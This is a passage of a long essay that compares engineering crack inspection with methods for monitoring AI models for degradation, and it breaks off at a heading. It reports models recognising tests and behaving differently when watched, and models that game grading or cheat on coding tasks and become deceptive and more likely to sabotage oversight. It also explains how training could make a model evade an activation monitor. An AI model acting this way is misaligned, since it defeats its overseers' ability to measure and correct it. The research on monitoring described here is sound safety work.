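Chauvin and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of test by running cheap checks constantly and a fuller examination when those checks raise an alarm. This would save a lot of money. DailyBench, an earlier project they mention, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The fuller examination can also detect smaller drops if it compares results question by question. But it needs a baseline, so someone has to run it at least once while the system is healthy.

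### Faults outside the beam

A fixed test can miss a fault for the same reason ultrasound can miss a crack at the wrong angle. When Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 affected only 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have missed it on about four days out of five. At the error's peak, the monitor would have hit the faulty route almost every day, but users were already complaining by then.

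A test that sends the letter "x" in a new conversation also cannot detect damage that builds up in the context or in a stored memory. LiveNerf uses a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings, so that changes in either don't affect the comparison. But Anthropic caused a problem in March 2026 by lowering the default reasoning effort, and a test that always requested high effort would not have detected it.

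Tests with fixed inputs cannot detect changes in the outside world. The kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues discuss would have given the same predictions for the same test patients throughout the nine years, so only data from new patients could reveal the growing error.

Just as inspectors test from several directions, operators can run the test inputs under several conditions, such as in long and short conversations, through different servers, and with the default settings customers currently get. Each added condition costs money and needs its own baseline.

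### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognise a test and act differently, whereas a metal part returns the same echo whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it has become common. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it.

Much of the recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models behaved about equally well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment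 has worsened, reasoning that such tests probably become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. In one test, OpenAI hid an illegitimate shortcut in a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-6 Astra never used it, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. But in about half the runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning discussed the grading, so its good behaviour may have depended on detecting that it was in a test. OpenAI later added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

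Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal state as well as in its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with tools for reading that state examined transcripts of simulated situations. It found evidence in 43% of them that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

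Test recognition can distort any comparison with a baseline. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% otherwise. If it recognises 30% of the tests, its measured rate is 7.6%. A successor with the same two rates recognises 60% of the tests, so its measured rate is 5.2%. The developer would see a fall of almost a third, although the new model is no safer in real use.

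The effect is less serious as long as the weights stay the same. A model that recognises a test today would probably have recognised it last month too, so comparing the two results is still fair. The test misses only changes in how the model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

Log probability tracking and B3IT are much harder for a model to fool. A change in the weights alters the probabilities whether or not the model recognises a test, and the model has no record of its old values to imitate. The provider is a more realistic problem. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could identify the monitoring requests and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model, though it would risk its reputation. A provider can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for some models on OpenRouter,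 which ruled out cheap one-token requests there.

### Tests taken from real use

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. The GPT-6 Astra card describes OpenAI using its own staff's Codex traffic to simulate deployment and forecast misbehaviour. Tests built from real requests should be harder to recognise than invented ones, and they cover tasks that people bring to the system.

An agent replaying a recorded task still needs replies from its tools, and if the tester has to invent them, small inconsistencies can reveal that the task is a test. Recorded requests also become outdated as people start using the system for other things, and privacy rules restrict which ones engineers may use. A replay can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests, a replay of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not triggering it.

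Another approach is to accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act, includes this behaviour. If the training succeeded completely, evaluation awareness would no longer matter. But to check whether it has succeeded, a developer needs to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is what better tests are meant to show.

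Testers can measure part of the effect by giving a model the same task in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one, then comparing the results. A large difference would mean that scores from the artificial version are a poor guide to real use. A small difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

### When the questions leak

Fixed questions can also mislead because a model, unlike metal, can memorise the answers. If the questions end up in its training data, the model can score well without having the ability they should measure. This cannot happen while the weights stay the same, but it can happen at any update. A new version might therefore be worse at mathematics in general and still do better on the old mathematics questions.

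Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep their questions private for this reason. But their daily tests send the questions to seven AI companies, so the protection depends on what those companies do with the requests. LiveNerf is more exposed because its questions come from public tests. Border inputs avoid the problem because a random one-token prompt has no correct answer to leak.

New questions solve the problem for a while. When OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could exploit known software flaws, it was concerned that the model might have learned about older flaws in training, so it built an additional test from flaws of the previous three months.

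But scores on new questions can't be compared directly with the baseline, because the new questions may be easier or harder. Testers can account for this by giving both sets to the same unchanged model. If it scores 70% on the old set and 64% on the new one, a later model that scores 64% on the new set has probably not declined. Outsiders can do this only while the provider still offers the old model, and they may need a sensitive test such as B3IT to check that it is unchanged.

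## Can internal measurements reveal hidden damage, as eddy currents do?

Fixed questions, old or new, test only a system's outputs. They miss an internal change that has not yet affected those outputs, much as a visual check misses a crack under the head of a rivet. Inspectors find many such cracks with eddy-current testing. Developers can look inside a model far more directly, because they can record all its activations, but it is harder to know which activations would change before the model's behaviour does.

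### How a coil finds a crack

The inspector holds a small coil against the metal. Alternating current in the coil produces a magnetic field that reverses direction many times a second, and this drives loops of current in the metal below. TWI, a British engineering organisation, explains that these eddy currents produce their own magnetic field, which opposes the coil's field and so affects the current and voltage in the coil.

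The coil's impedance is the ratio of that voltage to the current. Eddy currents cannot cross a crack, so they take a longer path around or under it. This weakens the opposing field and changes the impedance. The inspector moves the coil over the part and looks for readings that differ from those of sound metal.

Eddy currents are strongest at the surface and fade with depth. The skin depth δ is the depth at which they have fallen to about 37% of their surface strength:

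δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency of the current, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability (how easily it magnetises) and σ is its electrical conductivity. For aluminium with a conductivity of 35 million siemens per metre, a frequency of 1,000 Hz gives a skin depth of about 2.7 mm, and 100,000 Hz gives 0.27 mm. At three times the skin depth, only 5% of the current remains, so a crack there barely affects the coil. A lower frequency reaches deeper, but it makes small cracks harder to detect.

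The reading also depends on how the inspector holds the coil. If the coil tilts, the eddy currents weaken, just as they do near a crack. Impedance has two components, resistance and reactance, and a tilt usually changes them in different proportions than a crack does, so a trained inspector can often tell a tilt from a crack.

### Nudging a model's weights

The nearest equivalent for a language model is to change its weights very slightly and measure how much worse it becomes. Researchers usually measure this by the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

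The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how tightly the data constrain the trained weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a two-weight model. Suppose that changing the weights by small amounts u and v raises the loss by (u + v)². Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. The changes that keep the rise below a small tolerance ε form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. If the loss instead rose by u² + v², any change would increase it, and the tolerable changes would form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the strip to a tenth of its area and the disc to a hundredth.

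In general, the volume of tolerable changes shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc. For a model with d weights, λ is d/2 if the data determine every weight, and lower if some changes to the weights have no effect.

Real models have far too many weights for anyone to map this region, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

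λ ≈ nβ × (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the trained weights)

A program finds the nearby settings by taking random steps from the trained weights. It favours settings with a low loss, and a penalty keeps it from moving far away. Here n is the sample size, and β controls how strongly the program favours a low loss. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, the average loss across the settings hardly rises and the estimate is low.

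Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, has developed a related measure called susceptibility. It describes how one component of a model would respond to a slight shift in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They might ask how a head would respond if the data contained slightly more legal text. They do not need to retrain the model to find out, because they prove that the answer follows from random changes to the existing weights:

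χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss when only the head changes, loss on the shifted data − loss on the original data)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The same calculation works for a single token. If the changes to a head that harm the model overall also make a token less probable, χ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict that token. If those changes make the token more probable, χ is positive, and the head was probably suppressing it.

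Measuring tokens separately can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. In an example from *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a small change to the weights improves a model's predictions of code but worsens its predictions of poetry, so the overall loss stays almost the same.

Baker and colleagues studied a very small model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. The susceptibilities separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from those with other roles, in agreement with earlier research. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in their contexts, using a model with 14 million weights. They found 510 groups of tokens to which the model responded similarly, such as the opening brackets of mathematical functions. Half the groups matched features that another method had found in a somewhat larger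 model, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

Researchers have applied these techniques to models with as many as 9 billion weights, but Ji and colleagues warn that the usual settings can distort the result. In large models, the random steps may move each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate describes a different model from the one being inspected. A penalty strong enough to preserve the predictions also distorts the estimate, which then reflects little except the penalty. A tilted coil causes a similar error in eddy-current inspection, because the reading results from how the inspector handles the coil.

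Ji and colleagues therefore limited the changes to a region where the predictions stayed intact. They followed 144 components of a billion-weight model through 154 saved stages of training, as it partly learned to match brackets. When the loss became more sensitive to a component's weights, removing that component also tended to do more harm, and the two changes had a correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the measurement is less useful for identifying which component has changed.

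These experiments examine how models learn and what they have learned, but they do not compare a healthy model with a damaged one. If a deployed model's weights stay the same, so do λ and the susceptibilities, apart from sampling noise, so these measurements could help only after someone has changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they added noise to the strongest parts of weight matrices, but they used the results to explain a collapse, not to predict one.

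### Reading traits from activations

A model's activations depend on the context as well as the weights. At any point in the model's calculation, they form a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for a trait such as flattery, researchers take the average activations for flattering answers and subtract the average for ordinary answers. The position of a new answer's activations along that direction indicates how strongly the model is representing the trait.

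Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors uses directions of this kind for flattery, making things up and ethical behaviour. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), persona vectors can detect changes of character caused by fine-tuning. Their developers also proposed adjusting activations along these directions during training to prevent unwanted changes. For an inspector, though, it matters whether the reading changes before the behaviour does, and clearer evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

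### Bad behaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it to write insecure code. This effect, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour, is known as emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

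To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. This one had 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. The team selected the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most after the bad training, then added each one to the normal model's activations to see which produced misaligned answers. They kept ten, which also suppressed the bad behaviour when subtracted from the activations of misaligned models.

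The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It grew more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one.

The team also trained models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% for misalignment on 44 test questions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

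The feature changed first in the sense that a smaller dose was enough to move it. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment did not follow one model over time. An alarm at 5% would be difficult to classify. The model had passed the test and might never have misbehaved, in which case the alarm would be false. But it might also have been misbehaving in ways that the test's 44 questions do not cover.

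In another of the team's models, the internal reading pointed to a real problem that the main test had missed. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and also scored 0% on that test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than normal. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Emergent misalignment was also easy to repair. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

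*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering a feature the other way returned misaligned models almost to their baseline. This is good evidence that the features help to cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they change before the behaviour does.

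*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives more direct evidence on timing because it follows four models during fine-tuning. Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points, here the activations, by finding clusters and holes that remain as one connects points over increasing distances. In three of the models, the internal structure changed substantially while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 2 to 3%, about the level of noise.

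A tester who counted only refusals would have missed the change, but the researchers found that next-token probabilities also shifted between successive stages of training. The internal change was fastest at the same time as the change in these probabilities or, in several cases, slightly earlier. That is a small lead, and nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. Log probabilities are far easier to monitor and might have given almost as much warning.

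### Following a character through a conversation

A conversation can alter a model's behaviour without any training. Lu and colleagues asked three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights to answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activations across all the characters from the average for its normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. Activations high on this axis resemble those of the model's usual helpful character.

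The team had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four subject areas. The models stayed within their usual range when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Particular kinds of message had typical effects:

| Messages that kept the model near its usual character | Messages that moved it away |
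|---|---|
| Limited tasks, such as making a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional confessions |

Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position. They conclude that the position depends more on that message than on where the model was before. This suggests that the drift differs from wear, although it looks like wear on a graph. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, since they influence what the user writes next.

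The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, the model Qwen gave unethical advice after being prompted to play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is more like metal that bends under a load and springs back than like a growing crack.

To test whether the position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening turns by pairing each of the 275 roles with ten questions. They followed every opening with 440 different harmful requests. The position during the first reply, before any harmful request was made, had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies.

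However, the position was an imprecise warning, accounting for only about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm (the squared correlations). Models close to their usual character very rarely gave harmful replies, but models far from it did not always do so. Models playing a demon gave harmful replies more often than models playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. The opening turn also explicitly named the role, so a monitor that read only the text might have predicted the harm just as well.

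In a longer conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama's position fell gradually before it encouraged suicidal thoughts. By then it had also begun to claim a special relationship with the user, so a careful reader of the transcript could have become worried without access to the activations.

An operator who can read the position can also correct it. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping. If the position p falls below a limit τ, it changes the activations h to

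h + (τ − p)v

where v is the Assistant axis, scaled to a length of one. With a limit of 5 and a position of 3, for example, it adds two units along the axis. The team applied this to several layers of Qwen and Llama. It reduced harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60%, without lowering the results on four tests of ability. They chose the best settings from many on the basis of these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. None of the three models in the study was a frontier model, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

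### When a reading stops being reliable

After an update, a direction may no longer correspond to the same trait. If training rotates the trait's direction by 60 degrees, a monitor that still uses the old direction would measure only half of any movement along the new one, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Its readings would still look plausible, but they would underestimate the drift.

Some directions seem to survive a lot of training. When Lu and colleagues passed Gemma's role-playing answers through the version of the model from before it was trained as an assistant, the main directions were nearly identical in both versions. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after only brief fine-tuning, and they caution that longer training may require tools other than their method.

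Developers can recalculate a direction after each update by giving the new model the same roles and questions, much as inspectors calibrate an eddy-current instrument on a reference piece of the alloy they are about to test. But the new readings are on a new scale, so the developer needs a new baseline for healthy behaviour.

Each measurement also covers only part of what can go wrong. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often, but it was a different feature, associated with sarcasm, that made the model's facts less accurate. An alarm based on the toxic persona alone could therefore miss a model that had started to give false information. Wang and colleagues also knew which bad behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features without using the misalignment test, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but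 someone would have had to recognise that they mattered.

Other faults leave the activations normal at first. A bug made some of Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token. It acted after the model had finished computing for that token, so the activations up to that point would have looked normal.

Training can also make a measurement unreliable. Suppose a harmful behaviour depends on the sum of two activations, x + y, and a monitor reads only x. If the developer penalises high values of x during training, the model may learn to keep x at zero and raise y instead. The monitor then detects nothing, although the behaviour has not changed. Real models have many activations and many ways to produce the same output, so such a shift could happen in many ways.

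For this reason, a developer who wants to rely on an internal measurement should probably keep it out of training, or at least keep a second measurement that training never uses. Activation capping avoids part of the problem because it does not change the weights. But it makes the capped position less informative, because that position can no longer fall below the limit.

### How far do developers trust these tools?

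In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus from completely reverse-engineering models' internal workings to solving practical safety problems directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

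One reason to measure a model's internals is that outputs are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning stays inside the model, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it. Outsiders can do little about this in closed models, because providers rarely give them access to activations.

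Anthropic already uses production monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gives a similar warning about monitoring in general, noting that many of the techniques are new and that researchers still poorly understand how well they work and where they fail.

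## Can monitoring live use give early warning, as acoustic emission does?

Anthropic's production monitors read a model's internal activity while people use it. Engineers can also monitor metal in service, using acoustic-emission sensors to pick up the sound of growing damage. The sensors send no signal into the part, so it can keep working. The AI equivalent would be a signal in ordinary traffic that changes before the answers go wrong.

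### The sound of a growing crack

When a crack advances, it suddenly releases stored energy, some of which spreads through the metal as an elastic wave, a tiny vibration of the material. Under the definition in Beattie (2013), *Acoustic Emission Non-Destructive Testing of Structures using Source Location Techniques*, earthquakes and thunder are also acoustic emissions. The sensors that detect waves from a crack each contain a crystal like the one in an ultrasonic probe. Most systems exclude vibrations below 20,000 per second, which removes conversation and much of the background noise.

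With two sensors on a beam, engineers can calculate where a sound came from:

x = (L − vΔt) / 2

Here L is the distance between the sensors, v is the speed of the wave, Δt is the difference between its arrival times, and x is the distance from the nearer sensor to the source. Surface waves in steel travel at about 3,000 metres per second. If the sensors are 2 metres apart and the wave reaches one 0.2 milliseconds before the other, the source is 0.7 metres from the first sensor it reaches.

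Acoustic emission monitoring can cover a whole structure at once because the waves it detects travel a long way in many materials. It also shows which flaws are growing. *Acoustic emission (AE)*, a guide from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, notes that a small growing defect may matter more than a larger stable one.

But a crack that is not growing makes no sound, however long it is. BINDT says the signal's strength can indicate how fast a defect is growing, while *Acoustic Emission Testing*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), warns that a stronger signal does not necessarily mean worse damage. Either way, the signal does not give the crack's length, which the Paris law requires. Engineers also cannot repeat the measurement to check it, because each jump of the crack happens only once.

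Noise is the main practical difficulty. FHWA's *Bridge*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists the many possible sources of sound as a limitation. Beattie describes one in wind turbine blades, where loose surfaces rub together. The rubbing is loudest in the middle of each load cycle, when the load is changing fastest, whereas real damage is loudest near the peak, so an engineer who knows the load at each moment can tell them apart. Roads & Bridges' *BRIDGE MAINTENANCE* describes a different approach, used by researchers who monitored a steel bridge for 22 months. They first cracked a steel beam in the laboratory to learn what a fracture sounds like, then looked for similar signals from the bridge.

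How much warning an engineer gets depends on the material. According to Beattie, a strip of glass bent until it breaks will probably give a single loud burst at the moment of failure. A strip of fibre-reinforced plastic gives quiet emissions for a while, then a few louder ones, before it tears apart.

### Why silence under a familiar load proves little

In 1950, Joseph Kaiser reported that a metal sample makes sounds when first loaded, but when loaded again stays silent until the load exceeds its previous maximum. This Kaiser effect occurs because the small fractures that make the sounds are permanent, so the same load causes no new ones. For example, a pressure tank that has held 10 bar should be silent at 8 bar. BINDT therefore recommends a test load slightly above the normal maximum.

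Taken literally, the effect would make fatigue cracks inaudible, because each load cycle repeats the last one. But a crack that has lengthened since the last cycle has more stress at its tip under the same load, so it can make a sound again. Beattie says that the effect holds very well when engineers reload metal immediately, and less well in composites. Engineers use the exceptions as a sign of damage by calculating the Felicity ratio:

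Felicity ratio = load at which the sounds resume / previous highest load

If a part has carried 100 kilonewtons and starts making sounds again at 70, the ratio is 0.7. Beattie treats values well below 1 in a composite as a good indication that earlier loading did significant damage. Plymouth University's *Composites Design and Manufacture* cautions that the phenomenon has no rigorous definition. In a computer model of breaking fibres, *The effect of disorder on the fracture nucleation process* found that the Kaiser effect disappears when the fibres undergo random thermal fluctuations.

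A month without warnings on a familiar workload is likewise weak evidence that an AI system is working properly, but for a different reason. The record contains no information about demands that nobody has made. Claude Code's fault of March 2026, which kept deleting the model's reasoning, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so monitoring only uninterrupted sessions would not have found it, however long it continued.

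An operator could therefore record the heaviest demands the system has handled, such as the longest context or the most tool calls in one run, and regularly test it slightly beyond them. A counterpart to the Felicity ratio may also be useful. If an agent used to complete 200-step runs without alarms and now triggers them at 140 steps, the ratio is 0.7, and something has probably changed. Because a model's output is partly random, the operator would have to compare alarm rates over many runs rather than rely on a single early alarm.

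### A failure that the usual signals missed

The hardest test of live monitoring so far is Şenol's second study, which followed dialogues of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reports some events and asks about the current state. For example, a user might say that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and then ask how many it now holds. A program calculates the correct answer at every turn.

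Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in 30 dialogues each, adjusting the difficulty of the questions to each model. All three answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, 25 to 31% in turns 6 to 20, and 8 to 11% after that. The drop also occurred in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions cannot explain it.

An operator does not usually know the correct answers, so Şenol examined three signals that do not require them. Consistency is the share of agreement when the model answers the same question several times. Coherence is high if successive steps in the reasoning do not contradict each other, and stability is high if repeated replies resemble each other in meaning and wording. The complete results are for GPT-4o-mini:

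| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after the model had lost its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. These signals measure the quality of the model's reasoning, which was not what had failed. A model with the wrong number of crates in its context can reason correctly from that number and give the same wrong answer every time.

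Similarly, in Şenol's first study, on short mathematical tasks, the same three signals had almost no correlation with whether the model would fail at the end. Şenol also compared each model with a second copy that saw the user's messages but not the model's own replies, and recorded when each was ready to answer. A lag between the two showed that the model had fallen behind, but did not predict that it would.

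In the second study, a signal counted as an early warning only if it raised an alarm before accuracy did, rarely raised false alarms and worked in more than one model. No signal met all three conditions. One obstacle was that accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so no dialogue contained a healthy period to use as a baseline.

Şenol therefore also tried to detect deliberate changes in difficulty in dialogues where the collapse did not occur. A coherence-based alarm developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 11 of 18 changes with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma. But it also went off in dialogues where the difficulty had not changed, in 6 of 12 with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma. A later version raised almost no false alarms but detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes per model, usually later than an alarm based on accuracy.

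One conversation contains little data, which is part of the problem. In simulations, a monitor given a single conversation could reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it was about 0.5 or larger. When it combined 18 conversations, it could detect a drop of 0.1. Combining conversations helps an operator whose whole service is getting worse, but not a user whose own conversation has gone wrong.

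Prevention worked much better than monitoring. In the dialogues without a collapse, the model received only the new message at each turn and a summary of the current state that a program had calculated exactly, without the earlier conversation. Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65 to 71%, and 82 to 86% in the easy dialogues, compared with 10 to 14% with the full history. By the last turn, prompts were a few hundred tokens long with the summary and tens of thousands with the full history. Şenol expects summaries written by the model itself to work less well.

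These models are small or old by current standards. Even the hardest available questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, so the study does not show whether a frontier model would collapse in the same way. Şenol also did not test two promising signals. One is the model's uncertainty, calculated from log probabilities. The other is a comparison with a fresh copy of the model that answers the same question from a correct summary, which would supply the missing baseline.

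### Warnings before a repetition loop

Some failures have warning signs. A language model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor can raise an alarm before such a loop begins, using a procedure they developed called PREWARN.

The researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with seven or eight billion weights. Another AI model marked the first word of each loop, and people checked the marks in the test data. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and estimate whether a loop has begun or is about to. They used separate data to set each probe's alarm threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger it.

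The table covers the looping responses that raised any alarm and shows how often the first alarm came before the loop. Some alarms will precede a loop by chance, so the first column gives the figure for alarms at random moments. The "text rule" is the best of several simple formulas that need no training. For the adapted probe, the team also fine-tuned a copy of the model's layers below the probe.

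| Model | Random alarms | Best text rule | Simple probe | Adapted probe | Typical first alarm, simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25% | 30% | 66% | 72% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 36% | 59% | 58% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% | 26% | 39% | 108 tokens after |

The longest typical warning was 232 tokens, from the adapted probe on Apertus. At 50 tokens per second, that is less than five seconds, too short for a person to react but ample for a program to stop the response and start again. Apertus and Llama behaved like the fibre-reinforced strip. Mistral was closer to glass, because its probes detected almost every loop but usually only after it had started.

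A monitor that averaged log probabilities over recent tokens gave its first alarm before the loop in only 13% of the Apertus cases, fewer than random alarms did. A model assigns unusually high probability to the next token because it is copying an earlier passage, so the probability rises after the repetition starts.

The experiment also shows why published scores for monitors can mislead. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that raises an alarm when a response reaches the length limit. This rule can't give any advance warning, yet it scored above 0.998 for all three models because nearly all responses that reach the limit are loops.

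Probes with almost the same AUROC differed greatly in how early they reacted. When the team probed different layers of Apertus, the AUROC was always above 0.96, but the share of tokens flagged among the last 256 before a loop varied sevenfold. A developer who picks a monitor by AUROC may well pick one that mostly detects failures after they begin.

Even the good probes produce many false alarms, because loops are rare. The Apertus test contained about 3,650 responses, of which 116 looped. The simple probe raised an alarm on every loop, 76 times in advance, and also on about 200 responses that didn't loop. So only about a quarter of its alarms were early warnings of a real loop. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if it interrupts a surgeon or wakes an engineer.

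The warnings were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On prompts from two sources kept out of training, the simple probe's share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The probes may also be responding partly to length, because loops on Apertus and Llama typically start after a healthy response would have ended.

### Alarms that go off too often

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the word "fatigue" for a decline within a single response. They say that it is only an analogy and implies nothing about experience in the model. Their Fatigue Index is a weighted sum of three penalties, each between 0 and 1:

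FI = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A rises as the model attends less to the prompt. E rises when the model's uncertainty about the next token goes above or below a normal range, and D rises as its activations move away from where they were at the end of the prompt.

Marwah and colleagues computed the index for about 27,000 responses, mainly from OPT-2.7B, an older model. Over whole responses of up to 120 tokens, the index correlated with the amount of repetition at 0.82 to 0.86. Over the first 20 tokens, the correlation was only about 0.4. The index therefore mostly detects repetition that is already happening, and they do not present the early figure as a prediction. Some of the correlation also follows from how the index is defined, since repetitive text makes a model very certain of the next token.

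With a single threshold, the alarm switched on or off about 20 times per response. Marwah and colleagues reduced this to about 1.5 times by smoothing the index and using two thresholds, turning the alarm on at 0.50 and off only at 0.40. However, the index averaged about 0.82 and rose steeply within the first five tokens, so the steadier alarm was probably on for most of nearly every response. The team acknowledges that false alarms will occur but does not report how often they did.

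*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. In a simulator, the model completed 57 of 100 tasks, but 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

A probe trained to recognise the steps shortly before a failure achieved an AUROC of 0.972 within failed runs. With the alarm set at a level that only 5% of the steps in undisturbed runs would exceed, the probe raised an average of 3.32 alarms per undisturbed run.

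This can happen because a run has many steps. If each step of a healthy 300-step run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the run will have three false alarms on average, and only about one run in twenty will have none. PREWARN avoids the problem by limiting the share of whole responses that raise an alarm.

Some of the robot's alarms may have been correct, since 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs failed anyway. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs in which they counted the alarms, and they trained and tested the probe on tasks with identical starting positions. Both choices tend to make a monitor look better than it is. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They conclude that the activations contain information about coming failures, but that they have not built a usable predictor.

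### How the weather can hide damage

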